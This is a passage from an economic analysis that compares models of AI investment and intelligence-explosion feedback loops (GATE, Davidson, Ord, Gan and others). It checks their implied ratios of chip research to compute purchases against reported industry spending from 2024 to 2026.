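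The paper and the documentation also differ on what happens after the planner has made its choices. In the paper, the planner plans the whole simulation using the wrong returns, and the program then runs that plan with the correct ones. Chips improve faster than the planner expected, but it never revises the plan. Revising it every year would have taken much more computing. The documentation says instead that the wedge also lowers the actual benefits of research to society, which would make chips improve more slowly as well. A user who wants to study underinvestment needs the paper's version, because in the documentation's version research really is less productive and a smaller budget may be the right choice.

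Whichever version the simulator uses, the wedge applies only to hardware and software research, not to compute. This is a serious omission, because companies also fail to capture all the benefits of compute. A developer that buys chips to train a better AI system may have to share most of the gains with customers, and rivals may copy its methods. If buyers of compute captured a tenth of the benefit and the value of a chip stayed the same, compute spending would fall from $15 trillion to about $0.7 trillion under the adjustment-cost formula. The actual drop would be smaller, since chips become more valuable when there are fewer of them. Still, Potlogea and Ho's test doesn't show that uncaptured benefits are a minor reason for the gap, since it left them out for probably the largest part of the budget.

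### Would markets invest too little or too much?

Golub, an economist, thought the planner was a reasonable place to start, and pointed out that sufficiently complete markets would reach the same solution, apart from the effect of research benefits that funders don't capture. Golub said the "lowest-hanging fruit" for later work was to add taxes and subsidies and see how they change the path of investment.

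Golub also doubted that the correction should always reduce investment. If one company may end up with most of the market, firms can overinvest early to improve their chances of winning it. Companies also ignore some of the harm AI could do, such as political instability or the loss of control over weapons, so they may already spend more on research than is best for society. GATE's wedge can't represent overinvestment, because its range starts at 2 and it is meant only to reduce investment. Potlogea and Ho later acknowledged the possible harms, but Epoch AI hasn't added them to the model.

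The economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025), in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast, raised the related problem that GATE's planner does all training as one continuous run, while competing companies each train their own systems. Benzell suggested dividing GATE's training compute by five, for five leading companies, but thought this might slow AI by only a year. With GATE's default settings, a run one-fifth as large automates about 11 percentage points fewer tasks, so the duplication would matter a good deal at any given moment even if the delay were short. Fradkin guessed that companies' failure to capture the benefits of AI matters more than the extra spending caused by races. Neither offered an estimate for this comparison, and GATE can't be used to make one because it doesn't include companies.

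Both reviewers gave the model's prediction of 23 percent world growth in 2027 roughly a one in a thousand chance, and reading the paper hardly changed their minds. Potlogea and Ho agree that growth that fast is extremely unlikely. It would require the world to build and use an immense amount of compute within about two years, so the prediction is closely connected to the investment result.

### Fabs, superhuman researchers and the saving rate

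Greenblatt liked how GATE handles reinvestment in fabs but had almost the opposite complaint, that the model effectively ignores AI systems that work faster or better than people. Such systems might build fabs much more quickly or even find a way to make computers without the existing chip industry. GATE's most aggressive preset, meant to represent the 95th percentile, produced a milder takeoff than Greenblatt's median forecast.

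If AI could soon make fabs cheap and fast to build, the planner would have less reason to pay 90 times the normal price for chips now, but more reason to reach that level of AI quickly, which takes compute. Because GATE's adjustment-cost formula is fixed, the model can't show which effect is larger.

Greenblatt also noted that the model has no separate category for compute used in AI research experiments, and thought these experiments used more compute than either training or useful work. In GATE, software research takes only money. If experiments need chips, some of the planner's software budget would have to go to hardware, and better chips would make software research cheaper too.

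Epoch AI hasn't published a point-by-point answer to the two reviews. Potlogea and Ho reply to critics in general, noting that some economists find GATE too aggressive while some AI researchers find it too conservative. They acknowledge that GATE can't reproduce the common idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves without much more hardware or economic growth. In GATE, software can become many times more efficient within a year only if the whole economy also grows by more than about 1,000 percent. Criticism from both sides doesn't show that the model is about right, because it could overstate what people will invest over the next few years and still understate what AI could do for chip research later.

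Benzell objected mainly to letting the planner decide how much the world saves. Governments can change national saving by running deficits, and a race between countries could lead them to spend far more on AI than households would choose. Automation would also move income from workers to the owners of capital, who may save a different share of it. About a year before the podcast, Benzell had suggested a fixed saving rate to Tamay Besiroglu, who coordinated the GATE project, but the released model still lets the planner choose the rate.

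This is perhaps the most useful suggestion in the reviews for studying how to divide AI spending. A modeler could go a step further and set the total AI budget by a rule, then let the planner divide it between chips, hardware research and software research. A user could enter 0.3 percent of GWP, roughly what GATE's starting data imply, instead of accepting 24 percent. The split would still depend on uncertain numbers like λ, but it would no longer start from a world that puts nearly all its savings into AI.

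## Late 2025 to 2026: newer models and what they do about hardware investment

Most models published since GATE deal with AI research inside a company instead of the whole economy. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a reason for this narrower focus. It argues that better software might be enough for runaway AI progress, in response to skeptics who had often asked whether AI could build better chips fast enough. AI systems that can do all AI research could perhaps create dramatically better ones within months, on the same computers. That is too soon for a new fab to make any difference or for a new chip design to make much.

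Modelers who take this view still need some assumption about compute. Most assume either a growth path or a constant amount.

### Compute on a set path

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* supplies numbers for a scenario of AI development published in April 2025. In the forecast, the world's AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share grows 1.5-fold, so the company's compute grows about 3.4-fold. The company uses 35 percent of its compute for research experiments, 20 percent for generating training data, and 5 to 10 percent for running AI systems that do research. These shares are projections of how a company would divide its compute, which may not be the best way to divide it.

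The AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows the leading AI company until it builds superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Software improves through coding, experiments and "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Experiments need compute, and the modelers project the company's compute in advance, so faster software progress in a simulation doesn't bring in more chips. The model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still lists compute trends among the full model's inputs.

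The group lowered its projections for the leading company's compute and staff, which pushed its predicted date for superhuman coding AI about a year later.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* in 2026. The model cuts the number of parameters from 33 to 8 but also takes compute growth as given. Its median prediction is that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research and development by late 2032 if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates.

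*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines how slower growth in compute would affect AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The paper links time horizon to effective compute and applies Jones's research equation to algorithms, with the compute used for experiments as the research input. The model leaves out human researchers, partly because compute may be the main bottleneck and partly for simplicity. If compute for training and for experiments both grow at rate *g*, algorithms eventually improve at (λ/β)*g*, and effective compute grows at (1 + λ/β)*g*. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of effective compute in the long run. The equations give the effect of a slowdown in chip purchases on AI progress, but they don't cover how investors would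 react.

### A pause in which chips keep arriving

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies whether two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI development. Compute doubles every six months whatever the countries do:

$$K(t)=K_0\,e^{g_K t},\qquad g_K=\frac{\ln 2}{6\text{ months}}$$

At full speed, a lab uses 45 percent of its compute to serve customers, 50 percent to make AI more capable, and 5 percent for safety research. A pause stops the capability research but not the growth of compute, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. A country six months behind that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it broke the agreement after two years, it would have 16 times as much compute and would need only 5.7 months. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement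 is worth once this catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19.

The date depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. With Gan's other values unchanged, the same equations give about month 42 if compute doubles once a year. If compute stopped growing, the catch-up time would stay at about 15 months and the agreement would have no deadline.

The assumption is also harder to believe for longer pauses. Gan wants to test a proposal for a five-year pause, during which compute would double ten times, growing by a factor of about 1,000. Someone would have to pay for the fabs and chip research behind that increase while the agreement ruled out half of the chips' normal use. Negotiators could also limit chip purchases directly, which would amount to choosing *g*<sub>K</sub>.

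### Holding compute fixed

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers AI systems that do all AI research. The amount of research labor is then compute times software efficiency, or *C* × *A*, and Jones's equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Here δ sets the scale. Ord holds *C* constant, assuming that compute will grow much more slowly than efficiency once software improves itself. Efficiency then grows faster and faster if λ is greater than β. In this setup, more and more AI researchers run on the same stock of compute. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes it as the simplest model of AI improving itself. Ord points out that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec took the same mathematical step much earlier, but applied it to AI speeding up hardware progress.

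Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, fixes both compute and the number of human researchers because Tadepalli thinks compute is unlikely to be part of the feedback loop on the short timescales that worry people. The developer divides staff and the compute that runs AI researchers among research tasks to get as much research done as possible. Tadepalli leaves the division of total compute among training, experiments and AI labor to future work.

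In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) hold compute fixed in their main models to isolate the effect of better algorithms. They call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it continues without growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute. Under that definition, fixed compute is part of the question they ask, so it need not be a forecast that compute will stop growing.

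| Model | Total compute | Division among uses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Projected path | Assumed |
| Gan | Doubles every six months | Preset shares, which a pause changes |
| Ord | Constant | All of it runs AI researchers |
| Tadepalli | Constant | Chosen across research tasks |
| Cunningham and colleagues, main models | Constant | Fixed amounts |

None of these models has a budget for hardware research or chip factories. Only Tadepalli optimizes how compute is used, and only in part. Optimizing it is hard because the best allocation depends on an arbitrary deadline. A company that wanted the best possible AI system on December 31, for example, should spend its compute on experiments first and then switch entirely to training.

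### When the shortcut fails

The argument from short timescales supports a growth path that doesn't respond to AI progress, as in the AI Futures Model, better than it supports a constant stock of chips. A sudden jump in AI progress can't raise the supply of chips much within six months, but chips that companies have already ordered will still arrive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock is growing 3.3-fold a year, which adds about 80 percent in six months.

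How much the difference matters depends on the returns to software research, λ/β. If they are above 1 in Ord's equation, software progress accelerates by itself, and growth in compute only makes this happen sooner. If they are below 1, progress on a fixed stock of compute gradually slows. If compute instead grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows at

$$g_A=\frac{\lambda/\beta}{1-\lambda/\beta}\;g_C$$

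With returns of 0.8, efficiency grows four times as fast as compute. A modeler who held compute fixed would predict that progress fizzles out.

Researchers don't know whether the returns are above or below 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of simulations. Even with returns of 1.07, progress would accelerate very gradually, since in the long run of Tadepalli's model a tenfold increase in cumulative research would raise the growth rate by only about 17 percent. That would probably leave years for new fabs and better chips to matter, so the assumption of fixed compute fits Tadepalli's own central estimate poorly.

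The AI Futures Project's model has a similar problem. In 38 percent of its simulations, better research taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. In the others, reaching superintelligence depends more on the projected compute. Eli Lifland, one of the modelers, partly corrects for this by hand. With his settings, the model gives a 43 percent chance that superintelligence arrives within three years of fully automated coding. He raises this to 60 percent, largely because AI could also speed up hardware research, chip production and the rest of the economy. He thinks this speedup might make a substantial difference within as little as a year.

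A preset path can also turn out too slow or too fast. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's 2023 model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and updating the model for both gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives reasons to expect slower growth from here. Larger projects take longer to finish, and investors facing uncertain returns are likely to expand in steps, checking what each new system earns before paying for the next. If they do, compute growth will depend on AI sales, which a preset path doesn't account for.

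### When AI pays for more chips

In an extended version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues let higher output pay for more compute. A 1 percent rise in output raises additions to compute by 1 percent, whether the compute is for training, experiments or running AI researchers. Output can mean either the output of the whole economy or the revenue of one company. Investment doesn't depend on how the return on chips compares with the return on anything else. This rule resembles Davidson's after compute spending reaches its ceiling and stays at a constant share of output.

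The rule assumes that chip prices don't rise with spending, which is reasonable for one small buyer but not for all AI companies at once. Under GATE's cost formula, a 1 percent increase in spending during a rapid expansion buys only about 0.25 percent more chips at first. The larger stock then makes later purchases cheaper, so if spending keeps growing at a steady rate, compute eventually grows as fast as spending. Adjustment costs slow this feedback loop but don't weaken it in the long run.

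Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their numerical estimates because those loops are slower. They find that progress would sustain itself if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by 15 percent. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9 percent, so the software loop has about 60 percent of the strength it needs. Leaving out slow loops makes sense for judging whether progress is accelerating by itself now, but their condition for eventual acceleration adds up the strengths of all the loops, regardless of speed. Economic feedback could therefore supply the missing 40 percent, although they don't estimate whether it would.

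They also leave out research that makes chips cheaper, which could greatly strengthen the economic loop. If chip purchases get a fixed share of output and there is no hardware research, compute grows only as fast as output. If hardware research also gets a fixed share, price-performance improves too. With the long-run returns of 1.8 in GATE's paper, price-performance grows 1.8 times as fast as output, so compute grows 2.8 times as fast. With Davidson's figure of 5.2, compute grows 6.2 times as fast. These multiples would shrink as chips approached their physical limits.

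Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* separately estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself. It puts the chance at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. Most of the newer models concentrate on software, the loop that Forethought considers least likely to be sufficient. This focus is reasonable because software can improve fastest, but a result of "no explosion" in a software-only model is weak evidence of what happens over a decade.

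Forethought's explanation is qualitative and draws on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. Halperin and Houlden later worked with Davidson and Anton Korinek on *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), which models several research sectors. In this model, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output finances more research.

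An example with invented numbers shows why connections between sectors matter. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.7 percent and hardware progress by 0.4 percent, and a 1 percent improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.7 percent and software progress by 0.4 percent. Neither sector's growth would accelerate alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both technologies improve by 1 percent, progress in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, which is enough for growth to accelerate.

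In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, with only 5 percent automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. A singularity here means growth that would become infinite at a particular date if nothing stopped it. They also derive a condition for when a given pattern of feedback loops becomes explosive, which depends on the loops' combined strength. This is a different problem from the one GATE's planner solves.

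Six years is long enough to build several rounds of fabs, so construction times matter. Ord shows that a feedback loop can't produce a singularity unless the time each cycle takes approaches zero. Software developers might shorten their cycle from months to days, but a loop that runs through new fabs takes about two years per cycle. That loop could still produce very fast growth, but not a singularity unless AI also found a way to build fabs far more quickly.

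## 2024 to 2026: modeled research budgets against actual spending

The newer models have no budget for hardware research, so real research spending can test only Davidson's model and GATE. Companies' accounts show roughly how they have divided their money since 2024.

### What the chip industry spends on research

The 20 largest chip companies spent nearly $99 billion on research in 2024, 17 percent more than in 2023, according to a count by the analysis firm TechInsights reported by TechSpot. Particle.news' *Samsung's 71% R&D Surge Reshapes Chip Spending Rankings* puts their share of the industry total at about 96 percent, which makes the total roughly $103 billion. GATE's starting budget of $100 billion was therefore about right for 2024, although Epoch AI based it on company budgets from 2022, when Davidson put the total at about $80 billion.

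Chip research spending grew slowly before the boom. Design & Reuse's *Top Semiconductor R&D Leaders Ranked for 2014* (2015) gives an industry total of $56.0 billion for 2014, and Evertiq's *Industry R&D spending to rise 4% after 2020 record* gives $68.4 billion for 2020, an increase of 3.4 percent a year. From 2020 to 2024, spending grew almost 11 percent a year, or about 6 percent after US inflation. In 2021 the research firm IC Insights, which compiled the 2014 and 2020 totals, expected spending to reach $89.3 billion in 2025, but it passed that level in 2024.

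A rough total for 2025 can start from three companies with comparable figures for both years:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $16.5 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Nvidia | $12.5 billion | $18.5 billion |
| TSMC | $6.4 billion | $7.9 billion |
| All three | $35.4 billion | $40.2 billion |

The 2025 figures for Intel and Nvidia come from Asia Business Daily's *Spent More in Crisis*, converted at about 1,420 won to the dollar, and TSMC's comes from its own accounts. Together, the three companies raised their research spending by 14 percent. If the rest of the industry did the same, total research spending in 2025 was about $117 billion. Samsung's reported 37.7 trillion won, or $27 billion, is a poor measure of its chip research because it seems to cover the whole company; TechInsights counted only $9.5 billion for Samsung's chips in 2024.

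The estimate for 2026 is less certain. NVIDIA (2026) reports research spending of $13.4 billion for the six months to late July, 62 percent more than a year earlier. Its later results and its forecast of operating expenses suggest about $30 billion for the fiscal year, which ends in January 2027. If other companies raise their research budgets by 10 percent, the industry will spend roughly $140 billion on research.

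### Factories and purchases

TSMC spends much more on factories than on research. TelecomLead's *TSMC Delivers Record 2025 Revenue and Profit* gives the company's 2025 capital spending as $40.9 billion, about five times its research budget. In July 2026 TSMC raised its capital spending plan for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, which S&P Global (2026) attributes to faster investment in its most advanced chips and in packaging. Morningstar, an investment research firm, describes the increase as a response to cloud companies' larger budgets for 2027. 张's *台积电法说会* reports that TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way and that analysts expect it to spend $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027.

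In Davidson's data, TSMC's research spending grew only 4 to 5 percent a year. In 2025 it grew 21 percent in Taiwan dollars, so the boom has raised TSMC's research budget too. But revenue grew faster, so research spending fell from 7.1 to 6.5 percent of revenue.

Subtracting research from the total investment that Asia Business Daily lists leaves factory budgets of about $37 billion for Samsung (again for the whole company), $20 billion for SK hynix and $15 billion for Intel. Adding TSMC's factory budget brings the 2025 total to $112 billion, close to the whole industry's research budget.

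Purchases have grown fastest. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. That is 84 percent of their 2024 total, which was therefore about $250 billion. Tom's Hardware puts their 2025 total at about $410 billion. The companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, also expects the 2026 total to be nearly three times the 2024 total.

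US national accounts provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. That is about $430 billion at an annual rate. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, Juniewicz (2026) attributes roughly $250 billion of this, or 0.8 percent of GDP, to AI. Fitzgerald's totals imply that the four companies spent about $133 billion in that quarter, or $530 billion at an annual rate. If 70 percent of that was spent in the United States, the share Epoch AI uses for networking equipment, their US spending was about $370 billion at an annual rate. This falls between the two estimates from the national accounts, as expected, because the companies' budgets include some spending unrelated to AI.

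### Research per dollar of purchases

The table shows the ratio of the industry's research spending to the four companies' capital spending. The last column uses GATE's research equation to estimate how much one more dollar of research would save the world on later purchases, if purchases stayed at that year's level.

| | Hardware research | Four companies' capital spending | Ratio | Savings from one more research dollar |
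|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $103 billion | $250 billion | 0.41 | $0.69 |
| 2025 | $117 billion (estimate) | $410 billion | 0.29 | $1.00 |
| 2026 | $140 billion (estimate) | $730 billion (planned) | 0.19 | $1.50 |

The ratio fell by more than half in two years. A large error in the 2026 research estimate wouldn't change that, since even research spending of $160 billion would give a ratio of only 0.22.

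GATE's starting data have a ratio of 0.5. Its planner's best ratio with flat purchases is 0.29. The world happened to match that in 2025, but purchases rose 64 percent that year and are on course to rise 78 percent in 2026. The best ratio was 2.5 for a planner at the start of a ten-year boom with purchases growing 30 percent a year, or 0.8 with a higher interest rate. Under GATE's equation, a ratio of 0.19 would be best only if purchases were about to shrink by 7 percent a year indefinitely.

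Companies could have good reasons to spend less than the planner. If they capture two-thirds of the benefits of research, they would choose a ratio of about 0.19 with flat purchases. The planner would also choose that ratio if λ, the responsiveness of progress to spending, were 0.09 instead of 0.14, and Epoch AI's range for λ goes down to 0.0625. Davidson's equation makes the shortfall look much worse, since it implies that with $730 billion of annual purchases, another dollar of research in 2026 would save about $12.

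### If only AI research counts

Much of the $117 billion went to research on chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers. Gartner (2026) estimates that AI chips, including memory and networking parts, made up nearly a third of all chip sales in 2025. If AI chips also received a third of the research spending, their share was about $39 billion and the ratio was about 0.1. Under GATE's equation, the last dollar of research would then be worth about $3.

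Gartner expects AI's share of chip sales to rise further. If AI gets half of the industry's research spending in 2026, or $70 billion, the ratio stays at about 0.1 instead of halving as it does in the table. The halving would then reflect slow growth in research on other chips, not a shift by AI chip makers from research to production. Nvidia's accounts suggest some shift, though. The share of revenue it spent on research fell from 9.7 percent in the quarter that ended in October 2024 to 8.3 percent a year later and 7.3 percent by July 2026.

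The narrow count probably leaves out too much. TSMC's manufacturing research serves both phone chips and AI chips, so AI buyers benefit from work that other customers help pay for.

Purchases are also hard to define. Only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was for its cloud business, and about 35 percent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to data centers rather than servers and networking. If all four companies divide their spending as Google does, counting only servers and networking would raise the 2026 ratio of all chip research to purchases from 0.19 to 0.29. But other buyers also spend heavily. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists $60.1 billion of sales to the largest cloud companies, out of $107.6 billion of data center sales. If the four companies account for a similar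 share of all spending, the world will spend about $1.3 trillion in 2026, which would lower the ratio to 0.11. Gartner also forecasts $1.3 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure.

### Counting the same dollar twice

When Google buys an Nvidia chip, the price helps pay for Nvidia's research, so that money appears in both columns of the table. The overlap turns out to be small. NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, operating expenses of $9.2 billion and operating income of $77.5 billion. If research made up the same part of operating expenses as in the previous quarter, it came to about $7.7 billion. The $60.1 billion of sales to the largest cloud companies then breaks down as follows:

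| | Amount | Share of the four companies' $210 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's operating profit | $40 billion | 19% |
| Nvidia's research | $4 billion | 2% |
| Manufacturing and other costs | $16 billion | 8% |

The match isn't exact, because Nvidia's quarter ends almost a month later than the buyers' quarter and its group of large cloud customers may include other companies. Still, removing the research from purchases would hardly affect the ratio. Removing the profit as well would cut purchases by 21 percent and raise the 2026 ratio from 0.19 to 0.24. TSMC and the memory makers also earn profits on the same chips, so a full correction would raise the ratio further.

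Whether to leave out Nvidia's profit depends on whose decision the ratio describes. Google pays the full price, so a better chip saves it part of that price. For the world as a whole, the profit is a transfer from buyers to shareholders, so a better design saves only the engineering, materials and factory time that go into the chips. In GATE's equation, leaving out the profit lowers the savings from the last research dollar in 2026 from $1.50 to about $1.20, which is close to breaking even.

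Factory spending overlaps with purchases in the same way, since TSMC recovers the cost of its fabs from what it charges Nvidia. But most of TSMC's factory spending of $60 billion or more in 2026 is for chips that buyers will get in later years, so 2026 chip prices include little of it.

### Testing the modeled amounts

Potlogea and Ho put the best investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 60 times the four companies' capital spending that year. Adding the industry's research budget to that spending lowers the multiple to 47. If the four companies kept raising their spending by 78 percent a year, they would reach $25 trillion around 2032, though no one has shown where the money or the factories would come from.

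Nvidia's results also raise doubts about the adjustment costs in *GATE*. In the model, buying half as much compute as the world already has raises the average price to 3.8 times normal, and buying an equal amount raises it to 10 times normal. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, but its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) rose only from 73.4 to 74.8 percent. GATE's normal price may already include a premium, and some buyers wait in line instead of paying more. But Nvidia also reserves capacity in advance, which GATE's planner cannot do, and its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. A planner might therefore be able to get the same chips for far less than GATE assumes.

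Davidson's two growth rates, 17 percent for research and 22 percent for compute purchases, did unequally well. Starting from the 2024 figures, the rule gives these amounts for 2026:

| | Davidson's rule | Estimated actual |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | $145 billion | $140 billion |
| Compute purchases | $390 billion | $730 billion |
| Ratio | 0.37 | 0.19 |

In dollars, research spending has grown almost exactly as fast as Davidson guessed. His rule excludes rising salaries, so real research effort has probably grown more slowly than 17 percent. Purchases have grown more than twice as fast as under his rule. Davidson expected the ratio of research to purchases to fall by about 40 percent in ten years, and it fell by more than that in two. This comparison assumes that wake-up had happened by 2024, and the spending is strong evidence that it had.

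Davidson sets a ceiling for research of 1 percent of gross world product (GWP). In 2026 the research budget is about 0.12 percent of GWP, which is roughly $120 trillion, and at Davidson's growth rate it would take another 15 years to reach that ceiling.

Research budgets usually depend on sales. In 2025, Intel spent 26.1 percent of its revenue on research, AMD 23.4 percent and Broadcom 17.2 percent, according to Asia Business Daily. A research budget of 1 percent of GWP would be $1.2 trillion. If the whole industry spent as large a share as Intel, it would need $4.6 trillion in sales to pay for that. At Nvidia's 7 percent, it would need about $17 trillion, or 14 percent of GWP, which is more than Davidson's ceiling for all compute spending. Reaching 1 percent therefore gets harder as more chip revenue goes to companies like Nvidia.

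### Who could pay for more research

Chip makers have the most money to spare. Nvidia bought back $39 billion of its shares in the six months to July 2026, almost three times what it spent on research. In the next quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. If it added that much to its research spending every quarter, the industry's research budget would rise by 80 percent, from $140 billion to about $250 billion a year. This would speed up chip progress by 9 percent under GATE's equation and by 80 percent under Davidson's.

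Nvidia's managers have information about their own research that neither model includes, and they chose to return the money to shareholders. That choice could mean they think more research would achieve little, as a λ of 0.14 implies, or that they ignore benefits that would go to customers, as GATE's research wedge assumes.

Even the industry's profits couldn't pay for a research budget of 1 percent of GWP. Nvidia's operating income is running at about $310 billion a year. TSMC's is roughly $105 billion, based on its latest quarterly revenue and the operating margin it forecast. If both companies spent all of that on research, the world total would be about $555 billion, or less than half a percent of GWP, and they would have nothing left for taxes or new fabs. The planner's hardware research budget in GATE would be $4.5 trillion by the rough split of the $25 trillion given earlier, more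 than ten times the two companies' combined profits.

Chip buyers have a growing reason to pay for research themselves. Google's capital spending in 2026 will be about $200 billion. If 65 percent goes to servers and networking, a chip design that delivers 1 percent more computing per dollar saves Google about $1.3 billion a year. In GATE's starting data, the same improvement saves $2 billion worldwide. A company that designs its own chips can keep most of such a gain, and Google also sells TPU-based systems to others.

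But the buyers are short of cash. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell 70 percent in a year to $62 billion, and that Amazon, Google and Meta had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations. To fund research, they would therefore have to borrow or buy fewer chips. Moving a tenth of the four companies' 2026 budgets into research would raise the industry's research spending by about half, but under GATE's equation chips would improve only 6 percent faster.

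Governments can pay for research without expecting a profit. TrendForce's *Moore Threads, MetaX Reportedly Top NVIDIA in R&D Ratios* (2026) reports that chip companies listed in mainland China spent a record 107 billion yuan (about $15 billion) on research in 2025, as the Chinese government pushed for self-sufficiency. Moore Threads, a Beijing chip designer, spent about half its revenue on research in early 2026. The report doesn't give the state's share of this money. Much of the work aims to reproduce what foreign companies can already do. This work counts as research spending and may matter a great deal to China, but it does less to improve the world's best chips.

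Whoever pays, the money may grow faster than the number of engineers, laboratories and promising ideas that could make good use of it.

### How much of the benefit spreads

The case for subsidizing research depends on how much of the benefit goes to anyone besides the company that did it. Customers clearly get a large part. If performance per dollar is still rising 49 percent a year, the pace Epoch AI measured through 2025, the data center products that Nvidia sold for $107.6 billion in its latest quarter would have cost about $160 billion at the previous year's price-performance, so buyers gained about $53 billion in three months. The whole chip industry spent about $35 billion on research in the same period. Buyers will also benefit from these improvements when they buy later chips.

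Buyers pass on some of the gain. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Better chips account for a factor of only about 1.5, so most of the decline must come from software and other sources. Still, the overall decline suggests that competition leads AI developers to pass much of the benefit on to users.

Rivals seem to benefit less from Nvidia's research. Nvidia has kept a gross margin of about 75 percent while its sales doubled, which would be difficult if other companies could quickly copy its designs. Moore Threads and its competitor MetaX have to spend about half of their revenue on research, partly because they can't simply adopt Nvidia's knowledge, which US export controls make even harder to acquire. This evidence doesn't give a number for GATE's research wedge, because calculating it would require knowing the most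 buyers would pay for the better chips, and the companies' accounts show only what they did pay.

### Predicted and measured chip progress

Both models can also predict chip progress from actual research budgets. The table uses continuous growth rates, so Epoch AI's 49 percent a year becomes 40 percent.

| | Growth of price-performance, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|
| Cotra's trend | 28% |
| GATE's equation | about 27% |
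| Davidson's equation | about 31% |
| Measured by Epoch AI | 40% |

The calculation for Davidson's equation starts from $1.6 trillion of accumulated research at the end of 2022 and adds budgets of $88 billion, $103 billion and $117 billion. Cumulative research then grows about 6 percent a year, and multiplying that rate by returns of 5.2 gives 31 percent a year.

All three predictions are too low, and they are closer to one another than to the measurement. Davidson's and GATE's equations give very different results for a sudden doubling of research, but the budget rose only from $88 billion to $117 billion, so a plain trend predicts almost as well as either equation. GATE's equation would predict 40 percent only with about 15 times as much research.

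Davidson's equation predicts progress more accurately if research on AI chips is counted separately. In Davidson's data, dividing the 28 percent improvement in graphics processors by the 19 percent growth of Nvidia's research budget gives returns of about 1.5 instead of 5.2. Nvidia's cumulative research grew by roughly 25 to 30 percent a year from 2023 through 2025. Multiplying that growth by 1.5 predicts progress of about 40 percent a year, in line with the measurement. The agreement could easily be luck, since it rests on three years and one company, and TSMC and the memory makers contributed to the same chips. But it fits Davidson's view that designers can improve AI chips quickly for a while by specializing existing technology.

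Epoch AI's measurement also depends on its start and end dates, because nearly all of the gain came with the switch to Blackwell chips after mid-2024. Research budgets rose smoothly throughout, so neither equation could have predicted the jump. Nvidia's research spending is now growing about 60 percent a year, far faster than it would under Davidson's rule. The resulting generations of chips will be a better test of how strongly research spending affects progress.
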